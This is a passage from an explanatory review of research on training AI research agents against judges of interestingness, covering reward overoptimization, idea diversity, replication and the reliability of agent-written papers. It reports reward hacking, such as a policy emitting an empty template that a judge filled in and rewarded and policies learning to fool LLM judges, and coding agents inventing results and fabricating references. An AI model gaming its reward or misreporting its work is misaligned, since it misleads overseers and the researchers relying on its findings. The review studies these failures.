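An agent can do well on a problem it is given without being good at choosing problems. In *TasteVal*, somebody has already decided what is worth improving, and the agent can recover from a bad idea because each experiment gives it more information. In *TASTE*, the model sees only the text of the proposals, not any research results. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had not worked under the harder conditions.

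Differences in training explain another part of the contrast. Gong and colleagues' models were trained on thousands of past decisions from the field they were tested on, whereas Fable 5 had to predict researchers' preferences from a written rubric.

The models also differ in strength. Zhong and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive models, and Opus 5.5 was not among them. Stronger models might propose better research, but *TasteVal* does not test this because its agents never choose the problem.

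## What does a model learn when it is optimized hard against a judge?

Researchers usually test a judge on ideas that nobody wrote to get a high score from it. During training, each update moves the policy towards whatever the judge scored highly, so the judge soon has to score ideas unlike the ones in its test.

### The proxy curve and the true curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score, which stood in for true quality, rose and then fell. They fitted formulas to the gold curve. Their prompts were everyday instructions to a chatbot, not research ideas.

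If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The first formula is for picking the best of $n$ outputs and the second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$.

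Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for picking the best of $n$ outputs. The gain peaks at $d=2$, which takes about 150 outputs, and falls back to zero at $d=4$, which would take about 24 million, so selection overoptimizes slowly. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced. However, it reached a higher peak than selection in these experiments.

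*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Under the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of drift, measured as KL divergence.

### Why a good ranker can be a bad target

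Random errors in judging explain only part of the gap between the curves. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, ideas that score 4 points above the mean are truly only 2 points above it on average. But ideas with higher scores are still better on average, so random errors cannot make the gold curve fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Research proposals contain many similar cues. Proposals that name a precise biological mechanism may well be better than average because their authors tend to know more, but a policy can name a mechanism in every proposal without that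 knowledge.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to whether a model trained against it will learn to fool it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model, the policy, on mathematics problems, using language models to judge its answers against a reference. In one comparison of two related judges, the more accurate one scored 97.9% on ordinary answers and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy learned to fool the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one. Accuracy doesn't measure how often the policy already writes the particular wrong answers that the judge accepts. The researchers had made such answers more common beforehand, because the original model almost never produced them.

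The policy learned to fool judges only on hard problems. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. An attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.58 if the judge accepts six. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a trick that works when nothing else does. Research questions are often hard in this sense, since most honest attempts earn no reward.

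### The empty placeholder

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with research ideas. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose a method for a given research question. The questions came from accepted machine-learning papers, and a language model had removed any trace of each paper's solution. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, read the question, the proposed idea and the abstract of the real paper. It gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's central method and 0 if it didn't.

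This judge rewarded agreement with work that reviewers had accepted, rather than interestingness directly, because the researchers consider language models better at detecting similarity than novelty.

In one run, the average reward stayed near zero until about epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training questions), then rose sharply and levelled off near 1.0 by epoch 11. The model had switched from proposing ideas to writing an empty template, with a phrase like "your answer here" where the idea should have been. The judge was given the real abstract, so it filled in the template in its own reasoning, compared the result with the abstract, found an excellent match and awarded a 1.

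The researchers discovered this by reading outputs that had earned the reward. Judged by reward alone, the model had improved from very poor to almost perfect in five epochs.

A judge of interestingness usually has no reference answer, so it can't fail in exactly this way. A reference answer should make judging easier, but here it supplied the material for the exploit. A judge without one might still score a vague proposal too generously. Given "a new mechanism for faster recovery after knee surgery", it might fill in a good mechanism and score that. Anyone who looks can spot an empty template, but it could take an expert to notice that a proposal leaves out only the difficult step.

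### A judge that rarely says yes

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompting strategies for the judge. To compare the strategies, they collected 177 cases from their training runs, including hacked ones, and had seven experts decide by majority vote which ideas deserved the reward. In the table, precision is the share of rewarded ideas that deserved it, and recall is the share of deserving ideas that received it.

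| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one verdict | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Checklist of the method's elements | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of key terms | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Novelty review in several stages | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Debate between two analysts, decided by an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

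The researchers chose the debate, in which two copies of GPT-OSS-120B break the idea and the abstract into parts and argue about whether the methods match. A third copy reads the argument and decides. In the published example, one debater rejects an idea because it omits a proof and an application, then changes its verdict when the other argues that these are secondary.

The debate is less accurate overall than the single verdict, but Salimi and colleagues cared most about precision, because a false reward teaches the policy a trick it will repeat, while a missed reward slows learning. That reasoning is sound, and the table shows that accuracy alone would have given them little help in choosing a judge.

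The perfect precision is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Judging by the figures, about 56 of the 177 ideas deserved a reward, and the debate rewarded about 17 of them. A judge whose rewards were wrong one time in ten would still have about a one-in-six chance of giving 17 without a mistake. The researchers also chose the debate from dozens of designs by comparing their scores on these same 177 cases, which is a mild form of optimizing against a proxy.

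Low recall also hurts training. Suppose two of a group's eight ideas deserve the reward and the judge recognizes each with probability 0.3, independently. It misses both 49% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Another 42% of the time it rewards one and misses the other, and GRPO then makes the missed idea less likely, along with the six poor ones. Random misses only slow training, but if the judge mostly misses ideas with an unfamiliar description, the policy learns to avoid such ideas.

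Some good ideas also don't count as "deserving" here. An idea that solves the problem differently from the paper should get 0 even from a flawless judge, although finding such ideas might be the purpose of an open-ended agent. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals that resemble well-known work over radical ones.

Training against the repaired judge produced a model whose ideas experts preferred in most respects. PhD candidates supplied 30 open research questions, and experts scored the ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them.

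| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |

The comparison favours the trained model because it wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it considered most novel, while the starting model wrote only one. In an automatic evaluation on questions from ICLR papers, the novelty score rose from 3.77 to 4.14 with training alone and to 4.28 with selection added. If the experts' scores followed the same proportions, most of the gain came from training.

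### Length, wording and style

The placeholder was the strangest exploit Salimi and colleagues saw, but not the most common. The model also wrote ideas that were far too long, too specific to fit the question, or vague enough to fit almost anything. The single-verdict judge tended to favour long answers, so the researchers switched to a variant of GRPO meant to stop length from adding extra weight.

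Correcting for length alone probably won't be enough. The 2024 follow-up found that weaker models, and models allowed to drift less, relied more on simple cues such as length. A length correction changed the trade-off between drift and quality but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. The policy can still exploit other cues, which is a reason to combine several safeguards, as *TIGER* does with neutral rewriting and penalties.

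A judge's preference for its own style is harder to isolate. The best sign of it comes from Goel and colleagues' rubric experiment, where two graders' scores differed late in training and the higher scores came from a copy of the model being trained. Shared style could explain the gap, but the other grader, Claude Sonnet 4, may just have been better at grading.

Salimi and colleagues' results suggest that their automatic evaluator, also a Qwen model, favors elaborate proposals instead. It gave an earlier system, ResearchAgent, 4.12 for novelty on the ICLR questions, compared with 3.77 for the starting model. On the PhD candidates' questions, the experts rated ResearchAgent below the starting model, at 2.46 against 2.83. One ResearchAgent proposal for detecting false statements by chatbots drew on "holonomic brain theory" and the neural correlates of consciousness. The two sets of questions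 differ, so the reversal is only suggestive, but training a policy against that evaluator might encourage it to add such material.

Models can also learn to please human evaluators instead of doing the task, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp a ball, but that only learned to look as if it were grasping it. Because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth, their own curves don't measure this problem.

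### Old methods in new words

A judge that can't recognize an old idea in new words will reward it as though it were new. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) measured how often language models produce such ideas. Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. When the experts found heavy borrowing, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors to confirm it.

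The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24%. In seven of these, the proposed method matched an existing one step for step, and in the other five, a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. None of the documents credited its sources. The figure rises to 36% if we include cases where the authors couldn't be reached. Three of the confirmed cases were among ten papers by The AI Scientist.

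Automatic checks helped little. In the system that wrote most of the proposals, a language model searches the literature and compares each proposal with the ten closest papers, but this removes only about 1% of the proposals. All the step-for-step copies had passed such a check.

Reward training did not cause this reuse. The system prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet for hundreds of ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament judged by a language model. Gupta and Pruthi don't report whether the winners borrowed more than the losers, so the tournament's effect is unknown. All 50 documents were machine-written, so the study also doesn't show how often equally suspicious readers would find reuse in human proposals. It does show that a model can have an exploitable behavior before any reward training. A policy that already produces disguised copies a quarter of the time, with a judge that rarely catches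 them, can raise its novelty score by copying more often, without discovering a new strategy.

Many other machine-made ideas are small variations on known methods rather than plagiarism. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a system in which research agents share their papers with each other. Its developers read the more successful results and found mostly modifications of existing algorithms.

### Fewer kinds of idea

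A judge that scores ideas one at a time can't detect that they are all the same kind of idea, even if each one is sound, original and well written. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied whole collections of ideas in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and used a language model to identify four to eight earlier works that probably led to each one. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, and each proposed an idea. Another model sorted every idea, human and machine, by the kind of research gap it addressed and the kind of method it used.

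| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across kinds of motivation (1 = perfectly even) | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness across kinds of method | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Given papers on early walking and on pain relief after knee surgery, a typical model would propose a programme that integrates the two. A researcher would be more likely to replace one part of the existing treatment, or to separate two effects that earlier studies had mixed up. Chen and colleagues found that "integrate" was the main operation in 34.2% of the ideas from the two models they analysed most closely, compared with 2.35% of the human ideas. "Replace" was the main operation in 0.92% of those models' ideas and 9.13% of the human ideas.

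Reasoning before answering strengthened the pattern in Qwen3-8B, raising the share of ideas motivated by connecting separate work from 49.7% to 71.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were much less varied in motivation than the human ones, even though they scored slightly better for being specific and avoiding boilerplate, so poor quality alone does not explain the narrowness.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. It sets each one against thousands of research teams, and the prompt encourages a model to connect papers by giving it several and asking for gaps across them. However, Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts. They also found that ideas from different models were more similar to each other than to the human idea. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the same paper had an average similarity of 0.83,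 while their similarities to the human idea were 0.72 and 0.78. Using several models as judges or generators may therefore add less variety than their number suggests.

There is plenty of evidence that models produce similar outputs outside research, but it is uneven. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) made the best-known claim, reporting that 25 models asked for a metaphor about time produced only two main clusters, rivers and weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there was also a long tail of other images, including pickpockets and glaciers.

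They also object that answers to the same prompt look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded the original study's similarity threshold. Pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of the similarity. The original study had no human answers for comparison, but Chen and colleagues' study includes them.

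Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied. In the *IDEAFix* (2026) tests, however, ideas from different companies' models stayed similar as a group, even though prompts could make individual ideas more novel. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, note that separate sessions with a model tend to produce less diverse ideas than separate people do.

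### How much of the sameness comes from reward training?

Chen and colleagues prompted their models without training them against a judge of ideas, so the narrowness they measured was there before any such training. It could still have come from the general training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which found sameness in 23 models across 13 languages, describes the causes as unclear.

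In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested four models after instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward, and again after preference training and reinforcement learning. Answers to the same open-ended prompt were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar.

The preferences seem to start even earlier. When Fortier and colleagues had the base model Llama 3.1 8B complete a plain sentence about time, it produced varied metaphors. When they put a cheerful assistant's greeting before the sentence, 87% of the metaphors were rivers. They also fine-tuned the base model on a small set of examples with one chosen metaphor per topic. If the metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. If it was an odd one, such as time as a sandwich,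 the model didn't produce it until the example was repeated five to seven times.

These are metaphors, not research ideas, and the reinforcement learning in these models rewarded checkable answers. The small effect of the later stages therefore doesn't tell us how much a judge of interestingness would narrow a model. The mathematics of training with a drift penalty does show how the two causes would combine. In the ideal case, which Aouad and colleagues also use, the trained policy is

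$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\hat r(y)$ the judge's score for idea $y$ and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes ten "integrate" ideas for every "replace" idea, and $\lambda=0.5$. If the judge gives every idea the same score, the ratio stays at ten to one. If it scores "integrate" ideas one point higher, the ratio becomes 74 to one. To make the two equally common, it would have to score "replace" ideas about 1.15 points higher. So even a judge with no bias between the two kinds leaves the starting model's narrowness in place, and a slight bias towards the familiar kind multiplies it.

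Training can narrow the range of research ideas a model generates. Si and colleagues saw their model settle on a couple of simple proposals, but its reward came from experiments, not a judge's opinion. To measure how much a judge contributes to this narrowing, researchers would need to give a model the same questions before and after training against that judge and count the kinds of idea that remain. None of these studies of sameness makes this comparison.

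## Does rewarding interest draw research away from truth?

Rewarding interest may narrow an agent's range of ideas but still leave each idea sound. It could do more harm if it made the agent's findings less likely to be true. This could happen even if the agent runs its experiments honestly, because people often find unexpected claims interesting, and claims that informed people don't expect are more often false.

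### Why the same test is less convincing for an unlikely claim

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses. Its tests give a positive result for 80% of the true hypotheses (80% power) and 5% of the false ones (the usual threshold for statistical significance).

| | Half the hypotheses are true | One in twenty is true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 500 | 50 |
| True positives (80% of these) | 400 | 40 |
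| False hypotheses | 500 | 950 |
| False positives (5% of these) | 25 | 47.5 |
| Share of positives that are true | 400/425 = 94% | 40/87.5 = 46% |

If $\pi$ is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the share of positive results that are true is

$$\frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

The experiments are the same in both columns. The second column has more false positives and fewer true positives because more of its hypotheses are false.

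An unlikely hypothesis needs stronger evidence than a plausible one to become equally credible. If a test gives positive results for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16. Even odds become 16 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become 16 to 19, so the second hypothesis is still more likely false than true. For it to reach 16 to 1, the evidence would have to multiply its original odds by 304.

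Larger samples alone can't achieve this. Even if a test never missed a true effect, a positive result would multiply the odds by only 20, raising the share of positive results that are true from 46% to 51%. The agent could instead cut the false-positive rate from one in 20 to about one in 380, or repeat each positive test on new data. A second positive result would multiply the odds by 16 again, bringing that share to 93%.

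Selecting surprising results after the tests has the same effect as choosing unlikely hypotheses beforehand. Suppose 500 of the hypotheses are plausible and half of those are true, while the other 500 are long shots and one in twenty of those is true. About 86% of positive results will be true. If a judge rewards only the unexpected ones, 46% of the rewarded findings will be true.

Careless analysis makes this much worse. If an agent runs five independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports any positive result, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 23%. If one in twenty of its hypotheses is true, fewer than 19% of its findings would be true, even if it detected every real effect.

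The calculation treats every hypothesis as either true or false, a model that *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods* (2022) calls "simple and somewhat naive". It also applies only to the part of interestingness that comes from surprise. A judge might find a claim about early walking after knee surgery interesting because it affects every patient, which is no reason to think the claim is false. Long shots can also be worth testing, since 40 unexpected true discoveries may be more valuable than 400 confirmations, but the danger is that the 47 or 48 false discoveries earn the same reward.

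### Do interesting findings hold up less often?

In his 1971 essay "That's Interesting!", the sociologist Murray Davis argued that theories become famous for being interesting rather than true. On his account, a theory is interesting when it denies something its audience takes for granted. A theory that agrees with its audience seems obvious, and one that denies everything they believe seems absurd. Interest would therefore favour moderately unlikely claims over the most unlikely ones. But Davis drew on theories that were already well known, so his examples cannot show how often interesting theories turn out to be wrong.

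*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used citations as a measure of interest. It examined 80 papers from three projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed this test had on average 153 more citations than those that passed.

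Experts had also bet on the outcomes before the replications. Papers they considered less likely to replicate had more citations, as we would expect if people pay more attention to improbable claims. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they could not test this explanation.

The explanation may also be unnecessary. A commenter on Gelman's (2024) blog post about the finding argued that extreme results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention, so nonreplicable papers would be cited more even if reviewers applied the same standard to every paper. Gelman himself criticized the press release for reporting 153 more citations as "153 times more". Carol Ting, whose letter prompted the post, objected to calling a paper nonreplicable after one failed replication.

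Other studies don't consistently find the same relationship:

- Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, cite two earlier analyses of the psychology project in which replicated papers had slightly more citations, though neither difference was statistically significant.
- *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology.
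- *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020 had 3.4 more citations on average. Reproducing a computer model is an easier test than repeating an experiment on new people, however.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that pooling the three projects without adjustments gives a slight relationship in the opposite direction, so their result is suggestive but doesn't establish a general law about citations.

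Researchers also disagree about whether science corrects such errors. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap after the failed replications came out, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure. For 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, Clark and colleagues compared later citations with each paper's expected trend. Average yearly citations were about 14% lower than expected (20.8 instead of 24.1), and the decline grew over time. Other criticism could have caused some of this decline. Even if the failed replications caused all of it, most of these papers would still count as successes under a citation-based reward.

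The largest recent study is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance, and the typical effect was less than half its original size. The study lists a culture that rewards "interesting" findings among the possible causes, but didn't measure how interesting the papers were. It also warns that a failed replication can be mistaken.

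A replication rate of 49% could arise because scientists chose unlikely hypotheses or because they tested reasonable ones badly. Suppose every failed replication exposed a false positive. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 6% of the original hypotheses would have to be true. The replication rate would be the same if 20% of the hypotheses were true and poor methods had raised the false-positive rate to 21%. Rewarding interest could contribute to either problem.

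### How rewards can select for poor methods

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, explain how poor methods could spread even if no scientist ever cheats. *Cultural Evolution of Science* (2022) summarizes their model, in which many laboratories compete:

1. Each laboratory has methods that detect true effects with some probability. Methods that detect more true effects also produce more false positives, unless the laboratory puts in extra effort.
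2. Extra effort lowers the false-positive rate but means that the laboratory finishes fewer studies.
3. Positive results are easier to publish than negative ones.
4. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to pass on their methods, for example through students who start laboratories of their own.

Over time, careless methods become common because they produce more publications. Replication slows their spread but doesn't stop it. Smaldino and McElreath reviewed 60 years of research in the behavioural sciences and found that statistical power had not improved, despite repeated calls for larger studies.

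The model rewards the number of publications rather than their interest, but its logic would carry over to a judge who finds positive results more interesting than negative ones. GRPO also meets the conditions for this kind of selection, because a policy's outputs vary, some earn more reward, and the update makes the features of those outputs more common. If trying several analyses produces more exciting papers, training will reinforce that habit even if the policy plans no deception.

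Smaldino and McElreath also point out that rewarding citations may lead researchers to make risky claims on popular topics, because other scientists will cite those claims even if only to correct them. A reward model trained to predict citations could learn to favour such claims too.

Stewart and Plotkin (2021) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The natural selection of good science*. In their analysis, laboratories can use theory to choose between two sets of hypotheses, one of which is more likely to contain true ones. This choice restores high effort and keeps false positives to a minimum, even without replication. It also works better than giving laboratories the more promising set outright. A reward for surprise would push laboratories towards the less promising set.

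Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) argue in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* that open science and awarding some funding by lottery can slow the selection of bad methods. These results come from models of human laboratories and depend on the models' assumptions about effort and rewards.

### What happens when people carry out exciting ideas?

Two linked studies followed ideas from proposal to completed project. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared proposals from researchers with proposals from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the proposals were for better ways to prompt language models, on seven topics such as bias, coding and factuality.

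The system wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic and removed near-duplicates, which left about 5%. It then ranked the remaining ideas in a tournament, using an automatic judge that the researchers had tested on telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones. For the human ideas, 49 researchers each wrote one within ten days. The first author, rather than the automatic judge, chose the best machine ideas for a further set of 49.

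Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. A language model had rewritten every proposal in the same style, and in a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling human ideas from machine ones. The table gives average scores across all reviews, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas | Machine ideas, ranked by a model | Machine ideas, ranked by a person |
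|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machine ideas were rated significantly more novel than the human ideas in every statistical test, but the differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could have been due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since most researchers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only around the top 43% of their past ideas.

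When half of the reviewers picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility. A reward model trained on these overall scores would therefore learn a good deal about excitement and almost nothing about feasibility.

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out some of these ideas. The researchers chose topics they knew, then received a random idea from either a human (19 projects) or a machine (24 projects), without knowing which. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets but not the central method.

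Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas. Each project had four or five reviews.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

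The machine ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures at first and lower at the end. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The final differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once, so the study shows that the machine ideas lost their advantage but not that they ended up worse.

The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, some reviewers assumed a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". After the experiments, nearly all reviewers considered the results, and many noticed missing comparisons, poor measures or high costs.

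A judge who scores ideas as if they will work favours long shots. Suppose one idea would be worth 9 points if it worked and has a 10% chance of working, while another would be worth 6 points and has a 60% chance. This judge prefers the first, although its expected value is 0.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the second.

Six of the machine ideas also called for studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The drop was still significantly larger for the machine ideas when Si and colleagues excluded these six.

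The studies cover one model from 2024 and one narrow kind of research, so newer models might do better. Nobody trained the system on excitement or any other judgment of its ideas. A judge did help select the ideas, but the second study included no unselected machine ideas for comparison, so we can't tell whether selection made the drop larger.

### When the reviewer sees only the paper

Even after the experiments have been run, a judge can be misled if it reads only the agent's account of them. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three coding agents to choose a computer science question, run experiments and write a paper. Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 fields, for a total of 117.

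The papers went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic system, saw only the manuscript. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
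| Average score with code and results | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers whose results or methods didn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the planned experiments | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers scored slightly above the average for human submissions to ICLR (5.42), but the researchers judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. Access to the files reduced Claude Code's lead over Codex from 0.52 points to 0.09. Claude Code scored higher for novelty and significance, and Codex for the reliability of its results and references. A reward based only on the manuscript would have given Claude Code's papers a clear advantage and left out most of what Codex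 did better.

The errors included invented results, comparisons the agent never ran and components that existed only in the paper. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, an average of 13.2 per attempt, but spent the least time on the whole process. Codex planned only 5.7 and often presented its work as a pilot study, so it made fewer false claims but also had less evidence. Three agents are too few to show that ambitious plans cause fabrication, but the pattern suggests that agents might be more reliable if they planned only experiments they could finish.

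The paper-only reviewer was also poor at telling better human papers from worse ones. It gave accepted ICLR papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with a gap of 1.52 in the scores from the conference's own reviewers. An agent's papers could therefore match the average human score without being as good as the average human paper.

The two automatic scores aren't strictly comparable, because they came from different reviewers who saw different material. Zhang and colleagues also didn't review the human papers alongside their code and results, so we don't know how far those scores would have fallen. Comparing the papers with their files gives stronger evidence, because a reported number either matches the output or doesn't.

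### How much of this evidence concerns agents trained on interest?

None of the three coding agents received a reward for interest during the study. Their false claims show that a policy can already have the habits that a paper-only reward would reinforce, but not that such a reward would make those habits more common. The replication studies and the models of competing laboratories are less direct evidence because they concern human scientists.

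The most direct evidence comes from generators trained on citations or on a model's opinion of their ideas. Tong and colleagues' Scientific Thinker wrote an abstract that reported successful experiments nobody had run, but the untrained model did the same. A generator trained by Kargupta and colleagues wrote a proposal with an invented result, but they did not count how often this happened before and after training. AutoDiscovery can reward spurious surprises, but its reward only guides a search and doesn't train the model. To measure the reward's effect, researchers would have to train two copies of one agent, rewarding only one for interest, and try to replicate the findings of both.

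### Can a fixed record keep an agent honest?

Developers can make one kind of false finding harder to produce by recording the agent's prediction before it sees the result. Suppose an agent predicts that patients who have knee surgery on a Friday go home sooner. The data show no difference overall, so the agent checks 20 groups of patients and finds a gap among men over 70. Even if Friday surgery made no difference to anyone, the agent would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant gap, assuming the groups are independent. Without a record of its original prediction, it could write a paper claiming to have predicted the result for men over 70.

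*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* prevents this with an "experiment card", a fixed-format record that the agent can't change afterwards. The card pairs each prediction with its outcome, so the failed prediction about Friday surgery would stay on file. The agent could still propose the result for men over 70 as a new hypothesis, but it would need a new card and ideally new data. The system falsified one of its own hypotheses, and its findings redirected the project. However, the comparison described earlier doesn't show how many false claims the card prevented, because both arms used the fixed structure.

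Human scientists have a similar practice called registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study before its authors collect the data. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy recommend them because reviewers then can't favour a study for its exciting results. A developer could likewise reward an agent for its question and experimental plan before the experiment runs, so that the reward doesn't depend on whether the result is positive or negative.

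*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a more complete record, a research package that contains the code, the reasoning, the failed experiments and rejected hypotheses, and links from every claim to the raw output. Automatic checks could then catch many of the mismatches in the ResearchArena papers, which would leave people more time to judge novelty and importance. In tests on five open-ended tasks, records of earlier failures helped agents progress faster, but could also discourage a capable agent from trying something different.

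The program that runs an experiment should enter the result in the record directly, because an agent that enters its own results can permanently record an invented number. Even an accurate record can't correct a confounded analysis, such as one that ignores surgeons booking healthier patients on Fridays, or make an unlikely hypothesis more likely. If one in twenty of an agent's predictions is true, more than half of its positive results will be false even if perfect records keep the false-positive rate at 5%, and retesting is needed to identify them.

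## What changes when proposed ideas are also tested?

Retesting catches some false findings after an agent has made them, but developers can also use tests earlier. A judge can pick which ideas to test, the test results can serve as the training reward, or the system can learn a better measure of interestingness from later results. Most of this work is in machine learning and mathematics, where a program can run the test without a laboratory.

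### Judging first and testing the best

An agent can write a new machine-learning program in minutes, but training a model with it may take hours. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a judge to AIRA-dojo, an agent that builds a tree of solutions to a set task. One step works like this:

1. The agent takes the solution with the best validation score so far.
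2. It writes 15 modified versions without running any of them.
3. A preference model compares the versions in pairs in a knockout tournament. It can see earlier solutions and the scores they earned.
4. The agent runs only the winner and adds the result to the tree.

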